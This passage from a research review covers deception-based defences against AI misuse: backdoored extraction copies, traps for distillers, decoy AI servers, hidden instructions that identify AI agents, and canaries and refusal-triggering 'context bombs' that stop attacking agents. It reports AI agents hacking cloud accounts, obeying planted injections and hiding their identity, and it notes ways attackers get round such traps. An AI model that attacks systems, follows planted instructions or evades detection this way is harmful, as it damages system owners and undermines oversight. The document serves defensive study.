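The older methods protected classifiers. Suppose an image classifier reports that a picture is 90 percent likely to be a cat, 8 percent a lynx and 2 percent a dog. The smaller numbers help someone train a copy because they show which animals look alike. From 2019, researchers proposed distorting these probabilities to misdirect the copy's training while changing the top answer as little as possible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HoneypotNet* that an attacker's simplest response is to ignore the probabilities and train only on the top answer.

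The idea also transfers poorly to language models. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) compared several defences for a text API by measuring how often a copy gave the same answers as the original. Without a defence, agreement averaged 44.0 percent over five benchmarks. Distorting the outputs lowered it only to 42.6 percent and made the service 2.1 percent worse for honest users. On one financial benchmark, distortion raised agreement from 28.4 to 33.7 percent.

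Newer methods change the words themselves. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Antidistillation sampling, proposed by Savani and colleagues in 2025, shifts these probabilities towards the tokens that would most damage a model trained on them, while keeping the text plausible. The developer estimates this damage using a stand-in for the attacker's model. A stronger shift damages the copy more but also makes the answers worse for readers. Another 2025 method, MISLEADER, answers suspected extractors with a group of smaller models that are inconsistent with each other.

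The obvious countermeasure is to grade the answers, which the three US agencies say Chinese distillers already do. Suppose a provider spoils 30 percent of the answers it gives a distiller, and the distiller's grader catches 90 percent of the spoiled ones and never rejects a good one. (These numbers are invented.) The distiller discards 27 percent of everything and keeps 73 percent, of which the undetected fakes make up

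0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 4.1 percent

Grading the answers and discarding the bad ones removes most of the poison, but the distiller then needs 37 percent more queries to collect the same amount of data. Grading is easy for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and much harder for advice or long explanations. Distillers can also keep the final answers and discard the reasoning, or ask several providers and keep the answers they agree on.

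### A copy with a hidden flaw

HoneypotNet, a method by Wang and colleagues, lets the attacker copy an image classifier but puts a backdoor in the copy. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger, here a small patch in one corner of the image.

The attacker trains on their own clean images, so the defender can't insert the patch into the training data. Instead, the defender replaces only the last layer of the classifier with a new one, *H*, and tunes it by repeating three steps.

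1. Train a small "shadow" model on *H*'s outputs, as an extractor would.
2. Search for a patch *δ* that makes the shadow model choose the target label *y* whatever the image shows.
3. Adjust *H* to make L(*H*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) + L(*H*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) as small as possible.

Here *F* is the original classifier, *x* is an image, and L measures how far an output is from the desired one. The first term keeps ordinary answers the same, and the second links the patch to the target label. This link leaves slight traces in all of *H*'s outputs, so a model trained on those outputs learns the link too.

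After five kinds of extraction with 30,000 queries each, the patch controlled the copies' answers 57 to 92 percent of the time. It still worked when the attacker trained only on top answers, a method that had defeated the older distortions. It also worked on copies with a different architecture from the original, at rates of at least 52 percent. One tool for detecting backdoors couldn't distinguish patched images from clean ones, and one for removing backdoors had little effect.

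This defence barely reduces the copy's usefulness to the thief. On one of the datasets, a copy was 82.3 percent accurate with the defence and 83.0 percent accurate without it. The defence helps later, when the developer can use the patch to show that a suspicious product is a copy. An adaptive extractor could mix in data from elsewhere or retrain the copy on fresh labels, but Wang and colleagues tested neither. They also tested only image classifiers, and a copy of a chatbot might not inherit a flaw as readily.

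Deploying it is also dangerous. Step 3 trains *H*, the layer that real customers use, to respond to the patch, so anyone who finds the patch could use it on the original service. Wang and colleagues also suggest triggering the flaw to sabotage the copy, which would hurt people who use the copied product without knowing where it came from.

### Knowledge Trap

Dai and Dong's Knowledge Trap keeps the API's answers accurate but tries to make the extractor ask about the wrong things. It targets extractors who draw new questions from names and terms in earlier answers. For each field, such as medicine, Dai and Dong prepare 1,500 topics that are true but useless for passing a modern test in it, such as the ancient theory of the four humours. Each topic's entry mentions three others. When a user looks suspicious, the API adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. The extractor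 asks about that topic, then about the three others in its entry, and uses the rest of its query budget on the history of medicine.

With 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the trap lowered the copy's average agreement with the original from 44.0 to 37.8 percent. On a set of medical exam questions, the copy's accuracy fell from 58.3 to 50.1 percent. Preparing the topics for one field took about three hours and $5.

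Dai and Dong then tested the trap against extractors who knew about it. The results below are for the medical questions, where the normal reduction in agreement was 8.2 percentage points.

| What the extractor does | Reduction that remains |
|---|---|
| Tries to delete the added sentences | 7.0 points |
| Asks a second model to reject outdated topics | 6.2 points |
| Shortens, rewords and delays its queries | 5.6 points |
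| Also splits the 500 queries over 20 sessions | 1.1 points, give or take 1.4 |
| Keeps only answers that look relevant to the field | 10.2 to 15.8 points |

The last strategy backfired because the extractor threw away many genuine answers along with the useless ones. Splitting the queries across sessions nearly removed the effect, since suspicion resets in each session. Asking ordinary exam-style questions without following up on the answers also nearly removed it, leaving a reduction of 0.9 points. Large-scale distillers can easily do both. They also send millions of requests, and a trap with 1,500 topics runs out after about 1,500 queries.

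The reported safety for honest users needs a closer look too. The suspicion score for query number *n* in a session is at most

0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 + min(0.35, 0.7*n*/500)

where the two 0.15s are for long queries and for words such as "explain". The trap activates above 0.6. None of 8,242 benign queries activated it, but Dai and Dong scored these one at a time, and a single query can't score much above 0.5. Nor could any of their 500 simulated benign sessions, which were 50 queries long, score above 0.57. The formula first allows a score above 0.6 at query 72. That also conflicts with the paper's claim that the trap catches extractors at the fifth query. A student who asks a hundred long questions the night before an exam could set it off. On the other hand, all that would happen to the student is that some answers would end with a true but irrelevant remark.

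### How many honest users get caught?

Take an API with 1 million requests, of which 0.1 percent are malicious. A router with 98 percent recall catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks. If it wrongly diverts 1 percent of the 999,000 honest requests, that's another 9,990. The share of diverted requests that are malicious is

980 / (980 + 9,990) ≈ 8.9 percent

Ten of every eleven requests in the honeypot come from honest users. This share depends mostly on the false positive rate, as the table shows for the same 1 million requests.

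| False positive rate | Honest requests diverted | Share of diverted requests that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (HoneyRoute's larger test) | 249,750 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's stated upper limit for its safeguards) | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

A router's precision on a test set does not predict its precision on real traffic, because precision depends on how common attacks are. More than half of the requests in HoneyRoute's larger test were attacks, and no commercial API has traffic like that. If 5 percent of requests were malicious, a router with a false positive rate of 1 percent would have a precision of 84 percent. A provider therefore has to know roughly how common attacks are before it can predict how a deceptive defence will affect its customers.

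A small error rate per request also adds up over many requests. Someone who sends 100 requests, each with an independent 1 percent chance of diversion, has a 63 percent chance of reaching the honeypot at least once. In practice the errors fall on particular groups, so they are not independent. HoneyRoute tended to divert people who defend computer systems, and 43 of its false positives were harmless technical questions in Chinese.

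The harm to honest users depends on how the honeypot answers them. If 9,990 honest requests go to a replica that differs from the real model 7 percent of the time, about 700 will get a different answer, and some of those answers will be just as good. If the provider deliberately spoils the answers, up to 9,990 will get a worse one. ProAct activates only after a refusal, so most customers never see it, and its test on ordinary instructions showed no loss of quality. But models sometimes refuse reasonable questions, and a toxicologist who gets a fake answer instead of a refusal may spend an afternoon trying to make sense of it rather than looking elsewhere.

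Providers can reduce the damage by checking diverted requests a second time. Suppose a slower check also has 98 percent recall and 1 percent false positives, and its mistakes are independent of the router's. About 960 attacks and 100 honest requests would remain, so 91 percent of what remained would be malicious. The mistakes may not be independent, however, because different classifiers will often mistake the same honest security questions for attacks.

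### Is it wrong to give worse service secretly?

One ethical objection to secretly giving some customers worse answers, even with a good motive, is that they don't get the product they paid for. A customer whose account is blocked by mistake knows it and can complain, but a customer in a honeypot doesn't know anything is wrong and may use a wrong answer in a program or a medical decision. The practice could also make everyone else trust the API less, since any bad answer might be deliberate. Outside researchers who test a model's safety could end up publishing results about the honeypot rather than the model, because their requests look exactly like attacks.

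Attackers may have no claim to honest answers because they have broken the terms of service, but at a 1 percent false positive rate, only one in eleven diverted requests comes from an attacker. Bait also appeared in the answers to 116 of 300 benign requests, which makes it hard to maintain Jin's argument that HoneyRoute doesn't change anything visible to benign clients.

A better reply is that every defence sometimes affects legitimate customers, and some open defences harm them more. A wrongly suspended customer loses the whole service, perhaps for days, while a wrongly diverted one may get an answer as good as the real model's. This is a fair argument for the trained replica and for Knowledge Trap, whose additions are at least true, but it doesn't justify deliberately false answers.

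Providers can also disclose in their terms of service that they may alter or redirect answers when they suspect abuse, without explaining how they decide. Customers would then have agreed to the rule, and researchers and customers who rely on the answers for something important could ask for verified accounts that are exempt. Attackers would learn that deception exists, but distillers who grade the answers they receive already assume it does. Customers still couldn't tell from a general notice which of their answers were false, so a provider that alters answers should also contact wrongly flagged customers once it discovers the mistake. It could use the recorded sessions to identify which answers to correct.

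## What do decoy AI servers reveal about attackers?

Defenders can also use decoys to study attackers without waiting for one to find their own systems. Several teams have put fake model servers on the open internet and recorded everyone who connected. Many of the fakes imitate Ollama, a free program that runs downloadable models on the user's own machine. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, and a public search engine lists nearly 20,000 real Ollama servers that anyone can reach, so an open decoy looks normal.

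### The deployments

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four copies of a fake Ollama server called Ollure for 84 days, from June to September 2026. Ollure copies the format of Ollama's answers and error messages but has no model behind it. To imitate a real model's delays, it waits two or three seconds before answering an ordinary prompt, and almost a minute more if the visitor asks for a model that isn't loaded. Two of the copies gave the same fixed answer to every prompt. The other two kept track of what each visitor had done, repeated phrases on request and solved simple arithmetic. Elzer and colleagues placed one copy of each kind in a commercial cloud and the other two on a university network.

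HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón, imitates five AI services and passes what it records to a language model for analysis. Attackers can hide instructions for that model in their requests, so Yáñez and Tobón concentrated on protecting the analysis. They ran the decoys at one site for 20 days, mainly to test that protection, and did not map the attacks in detail.

The largest network belongs to Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports four weeks of traffic to 14 decoys that imitate Ollama and two similar programs, vLLM and LiteLLM. Vectoral built the network to supply data for its own product, and the company benefits if AI companies worry about abuse. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) is an academic study of a single server that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks.

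| Honeypot | Size and duration | Requests | Addresses | Requests per server per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure | 4 servers, 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site, 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |
| InferD | 1 server, 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |
| Vectoral's network | 14 servers, 4 weeks | 426,832 | 11,312 | 1,089 |

Only about 6 percent of the addresses recorded by Vectoral's network sent a request to generate output, compared with at least 36 percent at Ollure. Ollure's totals cover only requests to Ollama's own functions, while Vectoral's include general scanners looking for WordPress flaws or password files. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because most of Vectoral's addresses did send requests such as version checks or requests for lists of models. The 6 percent figure may therefore not hold for other decoys.

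### What the visitors wanted

Most of the traffic consisted of requests for information about the server, such as its version number or list of models. These requests made up 79 percent of the total at Ollure and 76.5 percent at Vectoral.

Visitors who did send prompts mostly sent test questions. About 60 percent of the requests to Ollure's main text function were arithmetic, such as multiplying 7 by 8. The most common test question at Vectoral was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a canned answer would be wrong. Visitors can use questions like these to check whether a real model is answering, and others to find out which one it is. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* suggests that knowing the model helps attackers decide whether to steal the owner's key to a commercial API, run up usage at the owner's expense, or move on.

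A small share of visitors went further. The table shows some of what Elzer and colleagues recorded.

| What visitors tried at Ollure | Requests |
|---|---|
| Download abliterated models (with refusals removed) | 501 |
| Read private files by giving a file path as a model's name | 55 |
| Create a new model under the name of a well-known one | 29 |
| Plant a message that asks the owner for a Bitcoin donation | 27 |
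| Get plainly harmful answers, such as drug recipes | 19 |

Others tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, make the server connect to its owner's internal network, or give the model tools for reading and writing files. One visitor created a model called Drakonchik, an "AI with a soul" instructed to recruit students for a supposed research institute.

Jailbreaks were also rare at Vectoral, where they came from only 32 addresses. Their rarity is weak evidence of how many people want harmful answers, since anyone can run an abliterated model (one modified to remove its refusals) at home.

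Free computing was a clearer motive. According to *Proof Over Prediction* by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, one group that had used up its paid credits treated a decoy as a backup supplier and ran a team of AI agents through it. Another intruder used a decoy to run an autonomous hacking agent against a French online shop. Elzer and colleagues saw no attacks on third parties through their servers, but Ollure can't generate real text, so no agent could have run on it. In October 2026, Sekoia, another security company, reported an intruder who stole credentials from a decoy and tried to use the decoy's AI agent to help with further attacks.

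The stolen keys matter most to a company that defends an API. InferD received 601 requests from three addresses, carrying a program that would have searched a real server for credentials to OpenAI, Anthropic and the main cloud providers. A second version with more features appeared three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it. Lenhard describes resellers who use stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk to sell access to American models at a steep discount. A provider that sees only a valid key may mistake the reseller's buyer for the customer whose key was stolen.

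### How quickly they came

The first malicious request reached Vectoral's decoys within five hours, and Hammouchi and Lenzini also received their first probes within hours, without advertising the server. Attacks on newly published flaws take a little longer to arrive. When a serious flaw in LiteLLM became public in April 2026, attackers were trying it on Zenity's decoys within five days. Zenity Labs reports in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* that attacks on some flaws began within a single day. Timing is probably the most useful thing that public decoys measure, because it shows how fast a company must install a fix.

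### Requests are not attackers

A few machines can produce most of the traffic behind a total as large as 426,832 requests. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses made 80,469 of them, or 88 percent, in eleven days. At Ollure, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single server, more than a fifth of the total for all four servers.

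Counting addresses can overstate the number of attackers, because one attacker can use many. About 65 percent of the addresses Ollure recorded contacted only one of its four servers. These addresses could belong to thousands of separate people, or to a few groups that use a different address for each target.

Many visitors to decoy AI servers aren't attackers. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan the whole internet to catalogue it, and researchers look for flaws in order to report them. GreyNoise saw two main campaigns and judged that security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind one of them. It judged the other to be a professional attacker compiling a list of targets, because the two addresses behind it had a history of exploiting known flaws. That history is reasonable evidence, but it concerns the addresses' past activity, and the most common prompt in this campaign was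 "hi".

Heavy traffic doesn't show that a decoy is convincing. Ollure's two simple servers received 203,303 requests and its two more realistic ones received 87,584, though both pairs were contacted by almost the same number of addresses. Elzer and colleagues associate the difference with automated programs that kept retrying. Visitors were slightly more likely to return to the realistic servers (69 percent) than to the simple ones (63 percent).

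### Which AI is attacking?

A honeypot can also help its operator tell whether a visitor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up an early honeypot for this in 2024. It hid instructions for AI agents in a fake server's welcome message, files and command results (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). An ordinary program can't follow such instructions, and a person needs several seconds to read them, so a visitor who obeyed within about 1.7 seconds was probably an AI.

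Palisade recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and found 8 possible AI agents, or about one in a million. One of the 8 was so slow that it was probably a human. The count also left out any agent that ignored the instructions. In Palisade's tests, agents running on GPT-4o had always followed the best-worded instruction, but newer models are much harder to trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a similar instruction on five newer models, asking each to report which model it was. Every agent recognised the trick, and none revealed its real name in 30 runs.

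*Say Shibboleth* therefore proposes a honeypot that gives the agent no instructions. (The title refers to a biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word.) The fake service holds something an attacker wants, such as passwords, and releases it only after the visitor completes plausible paperwork. To connect, the visitor must state which model is calling, and most agents answer truthfully at some point. The visitor must then write short notes, for example to justify a change to the system. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so a classifier can compare the notes with samples from known models.

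Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 15 models. The two traps that collected both names and notes identified the right model 90 to 92 percent of the time. The stated names alone identified it in 88 to 90 percent of runs, while writing style alone did so in 36 to 54 percent, compared with about 7 percent for guessing.

An agent also has a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. The harness affects an attack in ways that have little to do with the model. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, each in its own way, and harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run and whether they run several commands at once. A separate trap used these differences to identify the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. Half of its errors came from sessions of only four to six requests, which provided too little evidence. One of the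 four harnesses ran with only one model, so the test can't fully separate that harness's effects from the model's.

Attackers can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues ordered six models to give a false name, the stated name was right in only 8 percent of runs, down from 95 percent. A classifier that used writing style still identified the model in 77 percent of runs, down from 81. That is encouraging for defenders, but the test was fairly easy because it used a single task and the classifier already had samples of every model, harness and task involved. The researchers also told the agents to hide only their names, not their writing style. An attacker could disguise the style too by having a second model reword everything.

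Pasquini and colleagues suggest trusting the name an agent gives only if the defender has writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model by its writing style. This raised accuracy for agents that gave false names from 8 to 79 percent, because all the false names belonged to models outside the set of 15. The rule would fail if an agent claimed to be a different model from within the set, so a defender should also check whether the notes match the named model's style.

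This method links an attack to software, rather than to a campaign as HoneyRoute's attacker profiles do. A developer that recognised its own model behind an attack could search for the account running it. In a small live trial, one of the traps identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was among the systems tested, so the agent presumably gave its name.

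### Who never visits a public decoy?

An Ollama server normally runs models that anyone can download, so attackers have no reason to break into one to steal its weights. InferD's visitors mostly asked for small versions of free models such as Llama and Qwen. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that this is partly because a fake Ollama server attracts people who expect to find such models. Most visitors to public decoys resemble the amateurs and professional opportunists at the bottom of RAND's scale. A state agency that wants a frontier model has to get into one particular company, perhaps through a stolen login or an employee, and gains nothing by scanning the internet for open servers.

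More data of the same kind won't fix this. Suppose that none of Vectoral's 11,312 addresses belonged to such an agency (which the logs couldn't prove). When something never happens in *n* independent observations, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at 3/*n*:

3 / 11,312 ≈ 0.03 percent

This puts an upper limit on the agencies' share of the people who scan for open AI servers. It does not measure how many agencies are trying to steal frontier weights by other routes. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge a similar limitation for attackers who target closed or state-level systems.

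A capable attacker who finds a public decoy might soon leave. InferD never runs a model, so one question with a checkable answer exposes it, and Hammouchi and Lenzini expect the most advanced AI agents to ask such a question and leave. They recorded no long sessions by AI agents and no use of their planted credentials. They attribute this mainly to their set-up, since they had not spread the fake keys anywhere for attackers to find. They suggest planting keys where thieves collect leaked ones.

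An AI developer can learn more about serious thieves from decoys inside its own network, which only an employee or a successful intruder can reach. But these decoys get few visitors, so measuring how well they work usually requires controlled trials with recruited attackers.

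## How well do decoys work against human and AI intruders?

A good trial of decoys compares attackers who encounter them with similar attackers who don't. *Optional Traps* points out that few studies of AI attackers make this comparison on systems that are otherwise equally secure. Existing trials provide fairly convincing evidence that decoys catch AI intruders, but less convincing evidence that they keep the most capable ones away from the real target.

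### What people choose to attack

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested people with a questionnaire instead of a live system. Each question showed text that an intruder might see while looking around, such as a list of files or the header of a web server's reply. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps, and could leave everything blank. Of the 174 questions, 80 were harmless, 23 contained a real weakness, and 71 contained a decoy, such as a file called keys.json or a fake developer token.

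The participants were 35 security professionals and 12 players of capture-the-flag, a competition in breaking into practice systems. In 3,669 answers, they marked decoys for attack 37 percent of the time and recognised them as traps 15 percent of the time. The decoys were nearly as tempting as real weaknesses, which participants marked 44 percent of the time. Participants were also eager to mark things in general, and found something to attack in 44 percent of their answers to harmless questions.

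A decoy can also help by drawing attention away from a real weakness. To measure this, Kahlhofer and colleagues took questions with a real weakness and made a second version of each with a decoy added. Participants answered both versions, giving 216 pairs of answers. They marked the real weakness in 87 of the answers without a decoy and in 68 of those with one.

68 / 87 ≈ 0.78

Adding a decoy thus cut the share of answers that found the real weakness from 40 to 31 percent, a relative drop of about 22 percent. That is useful for something so easy to set up, but the result is based on only five kinds of decoy. Two of them, a fake API address and a fake developer's token, account for most of the effect. None of the other three had a statistically significant effect on its own.

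Marking a trap in a questionnaire has no consequences, so people may be bolder than they would be in a real break-in. But Kahlhofer and colleagues told participants that some questions contained traps, which an intruder wouldn't normally know, and some participants said afterwards that they had suspected traps everywhere. Some evidence suggests that the answers match real behaviour. Three of the decoy filenames came from an older experiment that put files on public file-hosting services and counted attempts to download them, and the three names ranked in the same order in the questionnaire.

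The results also help with naming a decoy. Participants attacked passwords.txt in 46 percent of answers but identified it as a trap in 49 percent. Filenames containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion. On that evidence, a fake model should look like an old checkpoint backup.

### The same questions for AI models

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai asked 21 AI models these 174 questions. The company's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports 10,962 decisions, which is three per model for each question.

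| | 47 people | 21 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the decoy for attack | 37% | 78.5% |
| Marked the real weakness for attack | 44% | 77.6% |
| Change in marking a real weakness when a decoy was added | −22% | +9.9%, not statistically significant |

Even the most cautious model marked 61 percent of the decoys for attack. When a model's written reasoning mentioned that a line might be a trap, the model still attacked it 73 percent of the time and avoided it 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98 percent of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10 percent, yet they fell for similar shares of the decoys, 73 and 68 percent.

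The AI models may simply have marked more lines of every kind than people did, rather than being twice as gullible. They marked decoys and real weaknesses at almost exactly the same rate, as would a model that marked every line. Checking this would require knowing how often they marked harmless lines, which the white paper doesn't report. Marking everything would make no difference to a defender who only wants an alarm, but it would explain why decoys didn't distract the models. A model would attack the real weakness as well as the decoy, while a person with limited time may attack only the decoy.

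In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that the models answered a single fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory of earlier questions. A live agent has to choose what to do first and can learn from what happens. The agent that ignored every decoy in the two sessions of *Optional Traps* was live. The questionnaire result is also hard to reconcile with evidence that live agents do less damage after a warning about decoys, since the models in the questionnaire were asked to look for traps and attacked them anyway.

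Horizon3.ai recommends making bait obvious, because the models took fake passwords and keys 83 to 100 percent of the time. Its white paper says people "recognize" such bait 46 to 66 percent of the time, but those are the rates at which people in the 2024 study attacked it, so obvious bait works on many people too. However, people identified passwords.txt as bait in half of their answers. A company guarding model weights has to worry about its own engineers as well as AI agents, so it should probably plant some ordinary-looking decoys alongside the obvious ones.

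### Decoys written for language models

Most decoys were designed for human intruders. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) introduces 15 techniques designed instead to exploit seven weaknesses of language models. The table gives an example for each weakness.

| Weakness | What the defender plants | Effect on the attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts what it reads | A log entry saying that all known flaws are fixed | Gives up on testing for those flaws |
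| Favours what is common in its training data | The version number of software with a famous flaw | Tries to exploit that flaw |
| Follows one lead to the end | 250 folders, one inside the other, with names like private_docs | Went to the deepest folder consistently over 20 trials |
| Has limited memory | More than 2,000 files for a search to list | Took 60 times as long over every later step |
| Invents missing information | Three files that each say the password is in the next | Imagined hidden files after 3 rounds and passwords after 8 |
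| Reads characters that people can't see | A web address with an invisible ending | Visits a different address from the one a person would, which identifies it as an AI |
| Has safety training | A note that forbids security testing on the machine | Stops because it lacks permission |

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested how an agent reacts to a single planted message. They wrote 249 messages and put each in 17 places, such as a filename, a web page or a login banner. The messages worked 55 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. A message containing false information counted as working if it ended up in the agent's notes, which alone would not stop an attack.

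The second test was a full attack on 11 practice machines by PentestGPT, a research tool for automated hacking, running on GPT-4o. It attacked each machine three times without any defence and three times with ten planted messages. The agent found a way in during 19 of the 33 undefended runs and none of the defended ones, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report as a 100 percent success rate for the defence. That rate includes three machines the agent never got into even without the defence, so it overstates the protection the messages provided, but the fall from 19 runs to none is still a large effect.

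It is hard to say how much of this would hold against a modern agent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues refined their messages on GPT-4o, the model they then defended against. PentestGPT also keeps only the last five commands in its chat history, so some of the weaknesses in the table may come more from that tool than from language models in general.

They argue that a defender doesn't need any single trap to be reliable. In one experiment, the attacker trained several detectors on examples of the traps and went by majority vote. This cut the success rate of each trap from 84 to 14 percent. If an agent meets ten such traps and each works independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

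1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ ≈ 78 percent

The detectors also made the attacker wrongly reject 25 percent of harmless information, which makes it miss some real openings. An agent that has learned to recognise one kind of fake message will probably recognise the next nine of the same kind, so a defender needs ten different kinds of trap to get near 78 percent. That figure assumes that the attacker's chance of spotting each trap is independent of the others.

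### How much warning does a canary give?

The most extensive live tests come from Tracebit, a company that sells canaries (decoys that raise an alert) for cloud accounts. In the first study, from June 2026, ten AI models attacked an account on Amazon's cloud, AWS, in 951 runs. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports that the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, which give control of the whole account. A canary raised an alert first in 95.9 percent of those runs, a median of 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action.

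Tracebit's co-founder Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls this an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack. A team protecting a large file would have a little longer, because copying the file takes time. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If the intruder needs administrator rights first, which takes 8 minutes from the first alarm, the defender has 21 minutes in total to cut the connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit per second, copying takes 133 minutes and the total rises to 141. The slowest alert that Zeltser describes takes 30 minutes, which would be too late at the faster speed.

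Tracebit had a good reason to do this research, but also a reason to want a particular answer. It describes AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like it, because its customers were asking whether canaries still worked. The timing result is still plausible, since a thorough search of an account will turn up some decoys.

### Text that makes the attacker's model refuse

In the second study, the canary was meant to stop the attack as well as report it. A *context bomb* is a short text that triggers the safety rules of the model that reads it. When the attacker's agent reads this text in a fake password, the model or its provider refuses to continue, which stops the agent.

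Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes tests on an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. Tracebit told five models to act as hired security testers and do as much as they could without destroying anything, but didn't tell them about decoys. In some runs the account contained one decoy password with a context bomb in it, and in the others it contained no decoys. Over 152 runs, the share in which the model became administrator fell from 57 percent without the decoy to 5 percent with it, and the share in which it completed at least one attack fell from 91 to 15 percent.

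| Model | What Tracebit counted | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Became administrator | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Became administrator | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed any attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any attack | 80% | 22% |

The text that makes an agent refuse depends on the model. Mentions of dangerous biology stopped the American models, while Chinese text on politically sensitive topics stopped the Chinese models when they ran on Chinese providers' servers. Finding texts that worked took many attempts. An agent has usually read tens of thousands of other tokens before it reaches the decoy, and by then most texts that trigger a refusal in a short prompt no longer trigger one.

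*Cloak, Honey, Trap* had already included triggering a model's safety rules among its 15 techniques, with the example of a question about explosives in a login message. Tracebit believes it was the first to use such text for defence, but its contribution was to show that the technique works on much stronger models in the middle of a long attack.

Context bombs are probably also the easiest of these defences to avoid. They rely on the attacker's model refusing to continue, and Tracebit had not yet tested them on models with their refusals removed. In the study's illustration, the message that halts DeepSeek looks like an error from a content filter. If the provider runs that filter, attackers can avoid it by running the downloadable model on their own hardware. They could also switch to another model after a refusal and continue from the same point. Anyone capable of stealing a frontier model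 could easily do any of this, so context bombs are most useful against less careful attackers who rent a popular model.

A further problem for AI companies is that they run many agents of their own, and one might read the decoy during routine work and stop. Tracebit suggests using texts aimed at models the company doesn't use. That would protect the company's agents but leave it exposed to intruders who use its own model.

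### Nine traps against seven models

Tracebit's third study, *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), is the most informative because it tests several kinds of deception separately. It covers 773 attacks by seven models on an AWS account. Each agent started with limited access and had two hours. Tracebit counted how many of nine objectives each agent reached, such as reading protected data or gaining higher privileges.

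The comparison runs already contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine techniques, first one at a time and then all together. One gave the agent encrypted files that took considerable work to crack, and another was a recovery service that kept it waiting and retrying. A third was designed to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

| | Ordinary canaries only | All nine techniques added |
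|---|---|---|
| Average objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Model cost per objective reached (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The cost per objective rose 23-fold, mostly because the agents reached so few objectives. Average spending per run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold, depending on the model. At $31 per objective, the cost is not much of a deterrent. Someone with $1,000, the most RAND expects an amateur to spend, could still pay for about 32 objectives. The extra time helps the defender more than the extra cost does.

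The most effective single technique that Tracebit described was a fake security test report that labelled the account's real targets as canaries. Four models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached an objective in 39 of 40 ordinary runs, but in only 2 of 40 with the report. Some agents read the warning and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched, so an attacker's fear of decoys can also protect real assets.

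If the attacker stops believing the report, it helps them, because it lists the real targets. A defender could reduce this risk by including some actual canaries in the list, so that an attacker who ignores the warning may still set one off. The company's own staff might also believe the report and leave a real weakness unfixed because they think it's a trap.

Some of the other techniques only caused delay. The encrypted files raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs. The delay helps only if someone responds to the canaries in the meantime.

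All 13 successes against the full set of traps came from three models. OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. The traps still slowed Astra down. Its runs averaged 81 minutes, compared with 9 without traps, and it reached an average of 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. The cost of each objective rose from about $2.30 to about $20.

Ten runs per model are too few for precise estimates. With 8 successes in 10, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent, and Opus's, with 3 in 10, from about 11 to 60 percent. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of three does is

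1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

provided that the defender doesn't react to the alarms from the first attempt. Tracebit left out runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, so refusals don't explain the results. They also don't show how the traps would work against an attacker who knows the techniques, and Tracebit expects its research to end up in models' training data before long.

### Striking back

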